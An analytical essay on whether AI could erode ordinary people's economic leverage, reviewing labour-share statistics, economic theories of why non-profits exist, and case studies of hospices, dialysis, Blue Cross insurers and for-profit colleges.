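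Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) make a similar argument in a series of essays called *The Intelligence Curse*. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of many oil-rich countries to neglect their people. Drago and Laine fear that AI will remove governments' and companies' incentive to invest in ordinary people. They recommend spreading AI that makes people more productive, and strengthening democratic institutions before the change comes.

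Critics of the essays object that economic incentives work slowly, and that a coup, propaganda or lobbying is more likely to make people lose control of AI-rich states. Defenders reply that fast technical progress speeds up economic pressure too, and that a crisis can bring on its effects suddenly, as the world wars did when they changed how industrial states were organised. Leaders can also act on an incentive as soon as they see it coming. The critics answer that speed and crises would help a coup just as much. This is a fair reply about which danger would come first, but the dangers are connected. A general strike can help defeat a coup, but it would achieve little if the country could run without the strikers.

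Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. It was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and its voters kept control of the money. That gives some hope to countries that have strong institutions before AI replaces much labour. Norway is only a partial test, though, because most Norwegians still work outside the oil industry and pay taxes on their wages.

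Davidson suggests that the state tax AI and use the money to give everyone some capital in advance. People would have to invest it and could spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new vote each year. They would still depend on the state to protect their property, but he points out that property owners already do. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that people would have more to lose, because someone who loses their savings today can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

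Pensioners are a useful comparison because they mostly do no paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them. One reason is that they vote, which could remain true after automation. Another is that workers expect to grow old and want the same treatment, which would matter less in a country with few workers.

### What the figures show so far

Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The article describes 2026 as on track to be the first year on record in which workers receive less than half. But the official series, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025), starts at 49.5% in 1929, so 2026 would be the first such year since 1929. The table adds later figures from the 2026 revision of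 the series.

| Period | Pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income |
|---|---|
| 1929 | 49.5% |
| 1970 (peak) | 58.4% |
| 2000 | 56.6% |
| 2014 | 52.2% |
| 2022 | 51.7% |
| 2024 | 51.4% |
| 2025 | 50.9% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 49.6% |

The share has fallen by 8.8 percentage points since 1970, and 6.7 points of that fall had happened by 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November that year, so generative AI came too late to explain about three quarters of the fall. It can account for at most the remaining 2.1 points, unless the share would otherwise have risen.

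AI's contribution is probably smaller than that. Customs duties, which have risen sharply, count towards gross domestic income although neither workers nor owners receive them. The economist Joel Prakken corrected for this and found no decline in labour's share more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. New York Fed economists, writing in Liberty Street Economics (2026), found that since the pandemic, the share's movements with the business cycle and the effect of activity shifting between industries have resembled those of earlier periods.

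Part of the older decline in labour's share arose because many doctors, lawyers and other business owners reclassified their earnings as profits to pay less tax. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* reports an estimate by Zidar and Zwick that this accounts for about a third of the fall. Barr said that a downward trend remains after adjusting for such effects, and that the fall has been especially steep over the past year. EconoTimes reports that he named three possible causes: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and weaker bargaining power.

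AI could also lower the share without replacing anybody. If a chipmaker with few employees earns enormous profits from the AI boom, national income rises much faster than pay. A stock market crash or a rival chip might reverse the change. So the 2.1-point fall would be weak evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' argument even if AI had caused all of it. On present evidence, the part due to AI doing people's work could be close to zero.

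A different official measure, which covers businesses outside farming and includes the self-employed, shows a slightly larger fall, from an average of 62.4% in the 1980s (S&P Global, 2026) to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics). Kulveit and colleagues describe the US labour share as remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century, but these figures no longer support that description. The long decline weakens their claim that the economy's dependence on workers has been constant. It also means that labour's share can fall a long way while the economy still sells mainly to people.

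Young workers may feel the effects first. Drago and Laine expect firms to automate junior jobs and then work upwards. In an early estimate from 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations had fared better. But in a study of Danish workers of all ages published the same year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours.

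Even serious job losses among young workers, including graduates, would barely show in national figures. Suppose young people in the most exposed jobs are 2% of all workers. If a fifth of them lost their jobs, employment would fall by 0.4%, and total pay by less, since they earn less than average. That could lower a labour share of 50% by at most about 0.2 percentage points. The shortage of experts that Catalini and colleagues expect would come only years after these job losses.

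Households are still spending more. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) lists consumer spending among the reasons output grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, although investment did more to speed up growth. This counts against any claim that people are already losing the ability to buy what they need. It is weak evidence about relative disempowerment, in which spending could rise every year while investment in AI rose faster. A lasting fall in consumer spending's share of output, now 70%, would be a better warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues would also track how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision, neither of which appears in the national accounts.

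## Why non-profits exist

Whether AI will leave less room for non-profits depends partly on why they exist. Almost every carmaker seeks profit, but profit-seeking firms run only 1,214 of the 6,093 hospitals in the United States, according to figures that Hwang and Lund cite. Non-profits seem to be at a disadvantage against profit-seeking rivals, since they can't sell shares to raise money and the people who run them may not pocket the savings from cutting waste. Economists and lawyers have several explanations for why non-profits survive anyway, and these lead to different expectations about AI.

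### Buyers who cannot check what they paid for

The most influential explanation is contract failure, which the legal scholar Henry Hansmann set out in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Famine relief is the clearest case. Someone who gives $50 to feed strangers in another country has no practical way to check whether the food arrived. The owners of a profit-seeking relief company could send $10 worth of food and keep the rest. The managers of a non-profit might be lazy or incompetent, but the nondistribution constraint stops them from keeping the surplus, so more of the money will probably go on food.

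Some customers can't easily protect themselves from poor service. Many people in nursing homes are too frail to judge their care, complain about it or move elsewhere, and often an insurer pays the bill. The owner of a for-profit home can cut the night staff and keep the money saved. Managers of a non-profit home couldn't take the savings as profit, so they have less reason to make the cut.

A profit-seeking company could make a similar promise by contract. Hansmann considered a broadcaster that asks for donations and promises that its owners will take no more than 5% of its income. Every donor would have to understand the promise and check the accounts. Non-profit law gives every donor the same promise and leaves the checking to the state, which is much less work for donors. But the state attorneys general who supervise American non-profits generally lack the staff to watch them closely.

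Hansmann accepted that non-profits might be less efficient, but he thought buyers would put up with some waste where they had good reason to fear being cheated. He thought they would prefer profit-seeking firms for standard goods that they could easily compare. He included medicines among these goods, because each purchase is small and buyers can switch. Several non-profits now sell medicines, including Civica, which American hospital groups founded in 2018 after repeated shortages of generic drugs. The hospitals could judge the drugs but could not get enough of them, so contract failure does not explain Civica.

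### Citizens who want more than voters will fund

In the 1970s, the economist Burton Weisbrod began his explanation of non-profits with shared goods, such as a nature reserve that protects a town's water. People benefit from these goods whether or not they pay, so firms struggle to sell them and governments often supply them. But an elected government tends to supply the amount that the median voter wants.

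A hypothetical town has five households, which want the yearly tax per household for a reserve to be $0, $20, $40, $90 and $150 respectively. A tax of $40 would beat any alternative in a majority vote, because three households oppose anything higher and three oppose anything lower. The two households that wanted a higher tax still want a bigger reserve, so they start a conservation charity. If all five had wanted to pay about $40, nobody would have started one. Weisbrod's theory therefore implies that non-profits will be more common where citizens want different things.

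The theory does not explain why the two households wouldn't pay a profit-seeking firm to enlarge the reserve. Explaining that requires an argument like Hansmann's, that a firm might keep their money. The theory also explains little about non-profit nursing homes, since a bed is not a shared good.

Lester Salamon, a political scientist, reversed Weisbrod's order of events in a 1987 article. He argued that voluntary groups usually act first, because persuading a few neighbours is easier than persuading a parliament, and that governments step in when voluntary effort falls short. Charities raise too little money, especially in recessions, when donors have less to give and more people need help. They look after some groups and overlook others. Wealthy donors decide what poor people need, and amateurs do work that calls for training. Governments can raise money reliably and give everyone a right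 to receive help, but they often struggle to adapt that help to individuals. Salamon therefore thought it natural for governments to pay for services and for non-profits to provide them.

Weisbrod's theory implies that non-profits shrink as public spending rises, whereas Salamon's implies that they often grow with it. Both can be right about different programmes. A new public library may force a charitable one to close, while most of a new budget for elderly care may go to homes run by charities.

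*Nonprofits and the Scope of Government* offers a reason for officials to hire non-profits in particular. No contract covers everything that might happen. A city might pay for a homeless shelter from October to March and then have a freezing week in April. A contractor that follows the contract to the letter will close at the end of March. One whose mission is to house homeless people is more likely to stay open, and a city that shares this mission can reasonably expect it to. In the paper's model, hiring a non-profit can be the best choice when its mission credibly signals that it will keep to the spirit of the contract.

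### Why a founder would give up the profits

Even if buyers prefer non-profits, someone needs a reason to found them. *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) showed that a founder can be better off giving up the right to profits, because buyers will pay her more.

In their model, the founder first chooses a legal form. She then sells one unit of a service and, after being paid, decides how good to make it. Buyers can't sue over poor quality because a court could not verify it, but they foresee what she will do and pay accordingly.

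For example, suppose the ideal quality is 5 and supplying quality q costs q²/2. Buyers would pay 25 for the ideal quality and 5 less for each unit of shortfall, so the price is P = 25 − 5(5 − q). The founder also feels guilt equivalent to losing 2 for each unit of shortfall. In a non-profit, she can't take the surplus as cash, but she can spend it on perquisites such as a nicer office or longer holidays, which she values half as much as cash.

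Once she has been paid, a profit-seeking founder chooses q to maximise

P − q²/2 − 2(5 − q),

and a non-profit founder chooses it to maximise

½(P − q²/2) − 2(5 − q).

Raising quality slightly costs q per unit and reduces the founder's guilt by 2. The profit-seeking founder therefore stops at q = 2. The non-profit founder pays the cost out of perquisites, so she feels only half of it and raises quality until q/2 = 2, or q = 4.

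| | Profit-seeking | Non-profit |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 | 4 |
| Price | 10 | 20 |
| Cost of production | 2 | 8 |
| Surplus | 8 | 12 |
| Value of the surplus to the founder | 8 | 6 |
| Guilt | 6 | 2 |
| What the founder ends up with | 2 | 4 |

The profit-seeking founder can't get the higher price by promising better quality, because buyers know she would break her promise. If she charged 20 and promised quality of 4, she could cut it to 2 after the sale, saving 6 in costs but adding 4 in guilt. A non-profit founder would also save 6, but those savings are worth only 3 to her, less than the 4 in guilt, so she keeps her word.

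Winning trust through non-profit status leaves a founder worse off than proving her quality would, though. A profit-seeking founder who could prove that she was supplying quality of 4 would end up with 10, so anything that makes quality visible, perhaps including AI, weakens the case for the non-profit form. Reputation and certification can both do this. Ordinary buyers struggle to judge diamonds, but jewellers don't need to be non-profits because the Gemological Institute of America grades the stones. Glaeser and Shleifer point out that the institute is itself a non-profit, presumably so that buyers will trust it not to favour the sellers.

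The non-profit form also loses its advantage when buyers care less about quality. In the example, profit-seeking is better for the founder if the price falls by less than 4.2 for each missing unit. It is also better if buyers would pay more than 29 for the ideal service, because half of a large surplus is a lot to give up. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a non-profit. The form reassures buyers only if the founder can't later convert the organisation into an ordinary company and take the money. American law limits this, although Glaeser and Shleifer acknowledge some abuses.

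The claim that even a completely self-interested founder might choose to start a non-profit is true if the penalty of 2 for falling short on quality represents lost standing among colleagues instead of guilt. But the founder must care about something besides money and comfort. Without any penalty for falling short, she would supply the worst possible quality under either form, and buyers would have no reason to pay a non-profit more.

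Glaeser and Shleifer also extend the model to donors who give without attaching conditions. A gift to a profit-seeking firm makes the owner richer but doesn't change her incentive to cut quality. A non-profit's manager benefits through perquisites, such as a fine office, and each one is worth less to her than the last. A gift that pays for some of them therefore leaves her less eager to cut quality to pay for more.

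This effect is weaker when the non-profit is already rich, so the model predicts that gifts fall as other income rises. Harvard and Yale got most of their money from state governments until the early nineteenth century and turned to private donors only after the states stopped funding them. The model may also explain why some universities with huge endowments limit themselves to spending 5% a year, since staying short of cash gives donors a reason to keep giving.

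### What donors cannot see and customers can

The law professor Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, objected that Hansmann had merged two different problems. The first faces donors. A donor to CARE, the aid charity, may know that it feeds hungry people but not whether his gift fed any more of them, whereas a man who pays a florist to send his wife a rose can find out whether she got it. The second faces customers, such as parents who pay for a nursery. They know that their child has a place but have difficulty judging how good the care is.

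Banning payouts solves only part of the donor's problem. If a university plans to spend $1 million on scholarships and receives a $100,000 gift for them, it can move $100,000 of its own money from scholarships to legal research. It has spent the gift as the donor asked, but students get no more in scholarships. Ellman drew on work by the economist Estelle James, who reasoned that a business would keep such a gift as income, whereas a non-profit must at least spend it on some part of its work. The ban therefore prevents an organisation from keeping the gift as profit, which is the use donors like least.

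Ellman argues that a charity's legal form is partly a label that helps it raise money. He compares it to the word "prime" on beef, which helps shoppers only if nobody may put it on cheaper meat. The label also appeals to people's moral feelings. A Salvation Army Santa who steals from the bucket disgusts people more than a crooked company director does, and many donors would dislike a charity that paid dividends even if it did more good with their money.

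Ellman argued that customers often need control over an organisation rather than a ban on payouts. The members of a social club or trade association can elect its board and replace it if the service is bad. This explanation fits Civica better than contract failure does, since hospitals founded Civica to supply themselves. Contract failure, Hansmann's explanation, still seems to fit nursing homes better, because residents too frail to complain are unlikely to organise an election.

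The distinction matters for any technology that gives people better information. A reliable record of how a nursery treats each child would remove much of the reason to prefer a non-profit nursery. A reliable record of where every sack of grain went would reassure CARE's donors that it wasn't stealing, but it wouldn't show what CARE would have done without a particular gift.

Some businesses help poor people without any ban on paying profits to their owners. Ofer Eldar's *The Organization of Social Enterprise* (2026) cites BancoSol in Bolivia and Compartamos in Mexico, for-profit lenders that have brought credit to many people whom ordinary banks ignored. They may manage without the ban because their customers are the people they are meant to help, and a borrower knows whether she got the loan, although it is harder to judge whether the loan was fair. Compartamos drew fierce criticism for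 its interest rates after it sold shares to the public in 2007.

### Managers who take it easy

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), published in the *American Business Law Journal*, challenges Hansmann more fundamentally. It argues that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profits, because poor work saves effort as well as money. The manager of a non-profit nursing home is not allowed to keep the money saved by poor care, but can still go home early. Quality then falls to the lowest level in both non-profit and for-profit homes, much as in Akerlof's market for second-hand cars.

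Adding effort to Glaeser and Shleifer's model shows when this objection holds. If each unit of quality requires 1 unit of effort from the founder under either form, quality falls from 4 to 2 in the non-profit and from 2 to 1 in the profit-seeking firm. The non-profit still provides higher quality, but the gap halves. If each unit of quality requires 2 units of effort, the effort offsets the guilt completely and both founders supply the lowest quality. The objection is therefore decisive for managers who want only income and leisure, and weaker for those who care about their patients. The article also calls it a methodological mistake to compare what the two kinds of manager gain by cheating. That seems too strong, since a rule that halves the gain should deter some people who would otherwise cheat.

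The article is more persuasive in arguing that buyers can't infer honesty from the legal form. A capable manager who chooses the non-profit form might give up $200,000 a year in profit, while an incompetent one might give up only $10,000. Glaeser and Shleifer's own model supports this, because when producers' costs differ, those with low costs tend to seek profit and those with high costs tend to choose the non-profit form. A family that picks a non-profit home may be getting a kinder manager or just a less efficient one. Comparing the quality of the two kinds of home could help show which, but economists often find it hard to measure quality that courts can't verify.

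*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* attributes the non-profit sector mainly to the supply side, including people who want to give, rather than to buyers' trust.

### Workers who give part of their pay

Much of what people give to non-profits is work. Volunteers supply nearly 40% of the labour in American non-profits, according to an estimate that Glaeser and Shleifer use. Paid staff can also give by accepting lower pay. A lawyer who earns $90,000 at a charity when she could earn $150,000 elsewhere is in effect donating $60,000 a year. Economists use the term labour donation for work that someone does for less than the market wage because she cares about the organisation's purpose.

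She has an obvious reason to prefer a non-profit, since in a profit-seeking firm her $60,000 might go to the shareholders. The economist Patrick Francois added a less obvious reason in 2000. If a devoted nurse in a profit-seeking hospital stops staying late, the owner may hire cover to protect the hospital's income, so the patients get much the same care either way. A non-profit manager has less to gain from hiring cover, so the nurse's extra hours make a real difference to patients and she is more willing to work them.

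Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak examined how such motives affect pay in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). For example, a tutor might be able to raise a pupil's chance of passing an exam to e, through effort that costs her the equivalent of $500e². She raises e until the marginal cost, $1,000e, equals what she gains if the pupil passes. If she has no interest in the pupil, a $500 bonus for a pass leads her to choose e = 0.5. If she values the pupil's success at $300, a $200 bonus produces the same effort. An employer whose staff believe in the work can therefore get the same results with weaker financial incentives.

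Besley and Ghatak found that competition for workers can help match people with organisations whose missions they share. A devout teacher and a religious school are both better off if he works there than if he works at a secular school, which would have to pay him larger bonuses. But an organisation whose workers believe in its mission may find it hard to change course, because they would be less enthusiastic about a new mission.

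A government department with a clear mission can also attract workers who believe in it, as can some companies. The theory therefore explains the value of a mission better than it explains why an organisation would forbid payouts to owners. The ban is most useful where workers suspect that an owner would profit from their goodwill.

The theory of labour donation suggests that non-profits should pay less than profit-seeking firms for the same job. Glaeser and Shleifer expect non-profits to be more generous to staff, because managers who can't take profits will spend some of the surplus on wages and working conditions. A charity could offer low salaries but long holidays, so comparing wages alone would not settle which theory is right.

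### Breweries, piston makers and purpose

None of this fits Carlsberg very well. Anybody can judge a beer by drinking it, yet a foundation controls the company and spends its dividends on basic research. Another foundation owns 99.9% of Mahle, a German maker of car parts, and foundations also own IKEA. Hansmann himself came to accept that foundation ownership has little to do with reassuring customers. In 2021, he and the economist Steen Thomsen suggested that founders use foundations to keep control of their companies after they die. But they found it puzzling that these companies do so well without shareholders in charge to discipline the managers.

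Hwang and Lund argue that a purpose can serve many of the functions of shareholders. It gives managers a goal and motivates staff, much as a mission motivates Besley and Ghatak's workers. Employees, customers and neighbours can also use it to hold managers to account. The company avoids the expense of satisfying powerful shareholders and is less likely to be forced by them to change direction. But people must believe in the purpose, and they are more likely to do so if the organisation gives up profit for it, which gives non-profits an advantage over companies that merely advertise their values.

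Foundation ownership can be important to a whole economy. Denmark has about 1,400 foundations that own businesses. Hwang and Lund cite an estimate that these foundations account for 5–10% of the country's economic activity and more than 70% of its stock market's value. The 70% figure overstates how widespread the arrangement is, because much of that value came from one company, Novo Nordisk.

The theory is convincing for a hospital or a newspaper, but it is harder to believe that the people who make Mahle's pistons work better because the profits go to a foundation. Many founders handed over companies that were already successful, so the companies' later success may owe more to a strong start than to foundation ownership.

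The chocolate maker Hershey is a difficult case for the theory. A trust that funds a school for poor children holds most of the votes. In 2002 it considered selling its stake to protect the school's finances, and Hershey's shares rose 25% in a day. Wrigley, the chewing gum company, offered $12.5 billion and promised to keep the local factories open. Townspeople protested, the state intervened, and the trust called off the sale. The trust's main purpose was to support the school, but the townspeople were mostly defending their town, which suggests that people who hold an institution to its purpose may enforce the version that suits them. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff argued in 2008 that blocking the sale had left both shareholders and society worse off.

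### Tax breaks and the reasons non-profits might shrink

A simpler explanation is that governments exempt many non-profits from tax and let donors deduct their gifts. Glaeser and Shleifer doubted that tax breaks were central. John Muir founded the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, in 1892, before the modern income tax. In 1994, 55% of American donors came from households with incomes below $40,000, most of which saved little or no tax by giving. But half of the money came from households with incomes above $100,000, which could save a lot. In another paper, Glaeser found it hard to imagine America having such a thriving non-profit sector without the deduction. The two positions are compatible, because tax breaks can make a sector much larger without being the reason it exists.

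The other explanations are mostly compatible too, since a hospice, a sailing club and a brewery can exist for different reasons. Contract failure seems to be the strongest explanation for non-profits that provide famine relief or care for people who can't speak up for themselves. Several explanations probably apply at once to non-profit universities and hospitals, which makes them harder to displace. Hwang and Lund note that non-profit colleges still dominate in America even though students can now consult detailed rankings, which Hansmann's theory suggests should have made these colleges less necessary. Rankings may be a poor guide to teaching, but colleges also have endowments, loyal donors and professors who care about their subject, and they would keep these even if students were better informed.

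| Explanation | What would make non-profits shrink |
|---|---|
| Contract failure (Hansmann) | Buyers and donors can cheaply check what they paid for |
| Unmet demand for shared goods (Weisbrod) | Citizens want more similar things, or governments supply more themselves |
| Partnership with government (Salamon) | Governments cut their grants or stop hiring non-profits |
| A founder's commitment (Glaeser and Shleifer) | Sellers can prove their quality, profits become very large, or founders can easily convert to a for-profit |
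| A label for donors, and control for members (Ellman) | Donors stop trusting the label, or members find outside suppliers that serve them as well |
| The wish to give (*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory*) | People have less money or time to give, or less desire to |
| Labour donation (Besley and Ghatak) | Machines replace committed workers, or profit-seeking firms attract them |
| Purpose in place of shareholders (Hwang and Lund) | Staff and customers stop believing in the purpose, or too few staff remain for it to motivate |
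| Tax breaks (Glaeser) | Governments withdraw them or extend them to profit-seeking firms |

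## What the record of non-profits shows

American non-profits grew faster than the rest of the economy for decades, but no faster after the recession of 2007–09. The table compares their output, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross value added* series, with gross domestic product (GDP). It also gives their share of private-sector jobs, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics has published for 2007 to 2022.

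| Year | Share of GDP | Share of private-sector jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 1.5% | |
| 1970 | 3.1% | |
| 1990 | 4.5% | |
| 2007 | 4.9% | 9.2% |
| 2009 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| 2019 | 5.4% | 10.2% |
| 2022 | 5.3% | 9.9% |
| 2024 | 5.3% | |

About a quarter of the rise in non-profits' share of output between 1970 and 2009 came in the last two years, when non-profits kept growing and GDP stood still. Hospitals and universities lose fewer customers in a recession than carmakers do. The share jumped again in the pandemic recession of 2020 but soon fell back, as O'Trakoun (2025) points out in *How Big Is the Nonprofit Sector?*

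Non-profits lost 4.5% of their jobs in 2020 and profit-seeking firms lost nearly 7%, but the firms rehired faster. By 2022 they had 2.2% more workers than in 2019, while non-profits had 1.4% fewer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonprofit employment in 2022 was 1.4 percent below pre-pandemic level* (2024) links the firms' gains to industries with few non-profits, such as warehousing. That can't be the full explanation, because between 2017 and 2022 non-profits also lost ground to profit-seeking firms within almost every field where non-profits are common (Newhouse and Abramson, *2024 Nonprofit Employment Report*, 2024). Non-profit nursing and residential homes lost over 17% of their workers in those five years.

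Non-profit output grew by 1.1% after inflation in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Real Gross Value Added* series. The whole economy grew by 2.1%, according to CTASC's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income*. But the price of what non-profits produce rose by 4%, so their share of GDP in money terms probably stayed close to 5.3%.

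### Mostly hospitals and universities

Health care, social assistance and education account for 83% of American non-profit jobs. Hospitals make up less than 0.5% of non-profits but employ at least a third of their workers, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. Figures for the whole sector therefore largely reflect hospitals and can hide large changes at food banks and theatres. If every non-profit outside health care, social assistance and education cut a tenth of its staff, total non-profit employment would fall by only 1.7%.

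Hospitals also make countries hard to compare. Canada's non-profits produced 8.5% of its GDP in 2017, up from 7.4% a decade earlier, according to Imagine Canada's *Non-Profit Sector Continues to Grow*. Imagine Canada (2025) put the share at 8.2%. But Canada's statisticians include "government non-profits", such as hospitals and universities. Hilborn Charity eNews reported that these supplied 73% of the 2017 total. Community organisations, the kind most people think of as charities, supplied about 16%, or 1.4% of GDP.

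In the United Kingdom, where the state runs most hospitals, civil society makes up only 0.8% of the economy, according to an official figure. The think tank Pro Bono Economics considers this too low, partly because charities are hard to find in the national accounts, according to Charity Times' *'True extent of civil society's economic contribution' revealed*. Gillan's *Improving how we measure the UK's voluntary sector* explains that the accounts' non-profit category leaves out many charities that earn most of their income from trading. Volunteers' time is also left out, although they supply about half of the hours worked in British civil society, according to estimates reported by Civil Society.

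### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

American non-profits got about a third of their income from government contracts in 2016, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. In early 2025 the Trump administration began freezing and cancelling federal grants. The Ohio Society of CPAs' *Data shows the nonprofit workforce has finally recovered from the pandemic* (2025) cites a rough estimate by the Chronicle of Philanthropy that non-profits had lost at least 20,000 jobs by July. That is about one in every 640 non-profit jobs.

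Growth in non-profit output also slowed, to an annual rate of 0.3% in early 2025 and less than 1% in the next two quarters, before recovering to 2.4% in early 2026, according to quarterly figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The cuts may have caused part of the slowdown, but their effect is hard to see in these totals because hospitals dominate them. The organisations most dependent on grants had small reserves. In a 2025 survey by the Nonprofit Finance Fund, more than a third of respondents had ended the previous year with a deficit, and more than half held less than three months' cash, according to The NonProfit Times' *Government Cuts Are Testing Nonprofits, Creating New Opportunity*.

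A later round of cuts may affect hospitals more. The tax and spending law of July 2025 reduces federal spending on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, by roughly $900 billion over ten years. Much of the reduction comes after 2026.

In the first year of cuts, non-profits lost jobs along with their public income. This fits Salamon's theory better than Weisbrod's, but donors may need more than a year to respond.

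### How hospice care became a business

Public money can also bring in for-profit competitors. American hospices, which try to keep dying people comfortable, began as local services staffed largely by volunteers. In 1983 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, started paying for hospice care. For-profits made up 30% of hospices in 2000 and 73% in 2020, according to RAND's *Care Experiences Are Worse in For-Profit Hospices Than in Not-for-Profit Hospices* (2023). By 2024 they made up 82%, according to *Hospice services* (2026) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

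The 82% overstates the change because many for-profit hospices are small, and together they cared for 60% of patients. Some of the new ones do not seem to be real hospices. California's state auditor found signs of fraud, including single buildings where dozens of hospices were registered. Medicare reviewed claims from 668 hospices in four states where hospice numbers had grown quickly, and expelled 122 of them.

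*Dying or Lying?* (Gruber, Howard and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of for-profit hospices quintupled between 2000 and 2019, while the number of non-profit hospices barely changed. Since then, the number of non-profits has begun to fall.

| | For-profit | Non-profit |
|---|---|---|
| Hospices in 2019 | 3,435 | 1,254 |
| Hospices in 2024 | 5,497 | 1,070 |
| Average stay, 2024 | 120 days | 71 days |
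| Average stay with a neurological condition, 2024 | 194 days | 129 days |
| Cost per day of care, 2024 | $147 | $214 |
| Margin on Medicare patients, 2023 | 13.7% | −1.3% |

Medicare pays hospices for every day a patient is enrolled, whether or not anybody visits. But a hospice does most of its work just after a patient arrives and just before the patient dies. Suppose it receives a flat $190 a day, spends $110 on an ordinary day, and spends an extra $3,000 on the first and last days together. It loses $1,400 on a patient who stays 20 days and makes $6,600 on one who stays 120 days. It needs a stay of about 38 days to break even, and half of hospice patients die within 19 days of enrolling. (Medicare's real rate falls after 60 days, which weakens the effect without removing it.)

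A hospice can partly predict from a patient's diagnosis how long they will stay. Cancer patients stay 51 days on average, while people with neurological conditions such as dementia stay 169. For-profit hospices admit more neurological patients than non-profits do, but they also keep patients with the same diagnosis longer, so diagnosis explains only part of the gap in length of stay. Gruber and colleagues found that patients diverted from non-profits to for-profits enter hospice earlier in the course of their disease.

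Congress foresaw some of this and capped total payments to each hospice at a fixed sum per patient, now $35,361. Because the cap applies to the average, a hospice can balance a few very long stays against many short ones. Over the two decades to 2019, for-profit hospices exceeded the cap in about 20% of the years they operated, and non-profits in 3%.

### Payment, capital, tax and management

The daily rate is probably the main reason for-profits entered hospice care, but it can't by itself explain the timing, since Medicare had been paying by the day for nearly two decades before they took over. The number of patients with dementia who used hospices also had to grow. In 1999, 4.4% of Medicare patients with dementia used a hospice, compared with 14.7% in 2019.

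Access to capital matters less for hospices than for most of health care, because a hospice that visits people at home needs few buildings, but it matters more when a hospice wants to grow. A for-profit hospice with $10 million of Medicare income and a 13.7% margin has $1.37 million a year to open branches, and can sell shares to raise more. A non-profit with a negative margin needs donations just to stay the same size. Gruber and colleagues found that for-profit and non-profit hospices start with similar numbers of patients, but that the for-profits are about 67% larger after ten years.

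Non-profit hospices lost ground even though they generally pay no income tax. The exemption may have slowed the change but didn't prevent it.

Management is the hardest cause to isolate. For-profits spend $67 less per patient per day, but this is at least partly because their patients stay longer, and many days in a long stay cost little. Non-profits that belong to hospitals also carry a share of the hospital's overheads. Freestanding non-profit hospices had a margin of 2.6%, so the disadvantage of being a non-profit is smaller than the averages suggest, though still large.

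Dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, has shifted to for-profits even more than hospice care has. For-profits ran 90% of American dialysis facilities in 2024, according to MedPAC's *A Data Book* (2026). The number of non-profit and government facilities fell by 6.8% in a single year. Medicare has covered most people with kidney failure since 1973, whatever their age, and pays for a standard treatment that a chain can repeat in thousands of clinics. Dialysis also needs machines and premises, so capital probably mattered more than it did in hospice care.

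### Insurers that converted, and colleges that did not

The Blue Cross and Blue Shield health insurers began as non-profits around 1930 and for decades insured much of the American middle class. Congress removed their federal tax exemption in 1986, on the grounds that they had come to resemble commercial insurers. In 1994 the association that owns the Blue Cross name began to let its members become for-profit companies, and over the next decade plans in more than a dozen states did so. Most of these are now part of one listed company, Elevance Health.

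Managers said they needed to sell shares to pay for computer systems and takeovers. Some surely did, but managers of a converted insurer could also receive shares in it. In 2003 Maryland's insurance commissioner blocked the conversion and sale of CareFirst, the local Blue Cross insurer. The commissioner found that CareFirst had not shown a need to convert, and criticised the large payments planned for its executives. Most non-profit Blues never converted, and many are still large, so selling shares can't have been essential everywhere.

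When a non-profit becomes a for-profit company, American law generally requires its value to stay in charitable hands. When Blue Cross of California converted in 1996, over $3 billion went to two new health foundations. Non-profits' share of the insurance business fell, and their assets went to fund grants. Whether the public gained depends on what the foundations did with the money and what happened to customers. The economist Leemore Dafny (2019) studied conversions in 11 states and found that premiums rose where the converted insurer had a large market share, and that rivals there raised their premiums too. She concluded that for-profit insurers are more likely than non-profits to use their market power.

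Private higher education is the best example of non-profits withstanding competition from for-profits. For-profit colleges taught about 3% of American students in 2000 and nearly 10% in 2010. Federal grants and loans paid most of the fees at these colleges, as Medicare pays most hospice bills. Stephanie Cellini and Claudia Goldin (2014) found that for-profit colleges whose students could get federal aid charged about 75% more than similar ones whose students could not.

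After many students had left with large debts and qualifications that employers ignored, the government tightened the rules. Two of the biggest chains, Corinthian and ITT, collapsed in 2015 and 2016, and the for-profit share of students fell by roughly half. Non-profits still have 70% of the jobs in private education. Reputation, endowments and loyal graduates protected the old colleges, but the tighter public rules also helped them a good deal. The equivalent in hospice care would be for Medicare to pay much less for the uneventful middle of a long stay.

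### Baumol's cost disease

Non-profits cluster in work that is hard to speed up, such as teaching a seminar or washing a patient. In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen asked why theatres and orchestras were short of money even in prosperous years. They argued that when some industries become more productive, wages rise across the whole economy, and services that have not become more productive must pay the higher wages too. This effect is now called Baumol's cost disease.

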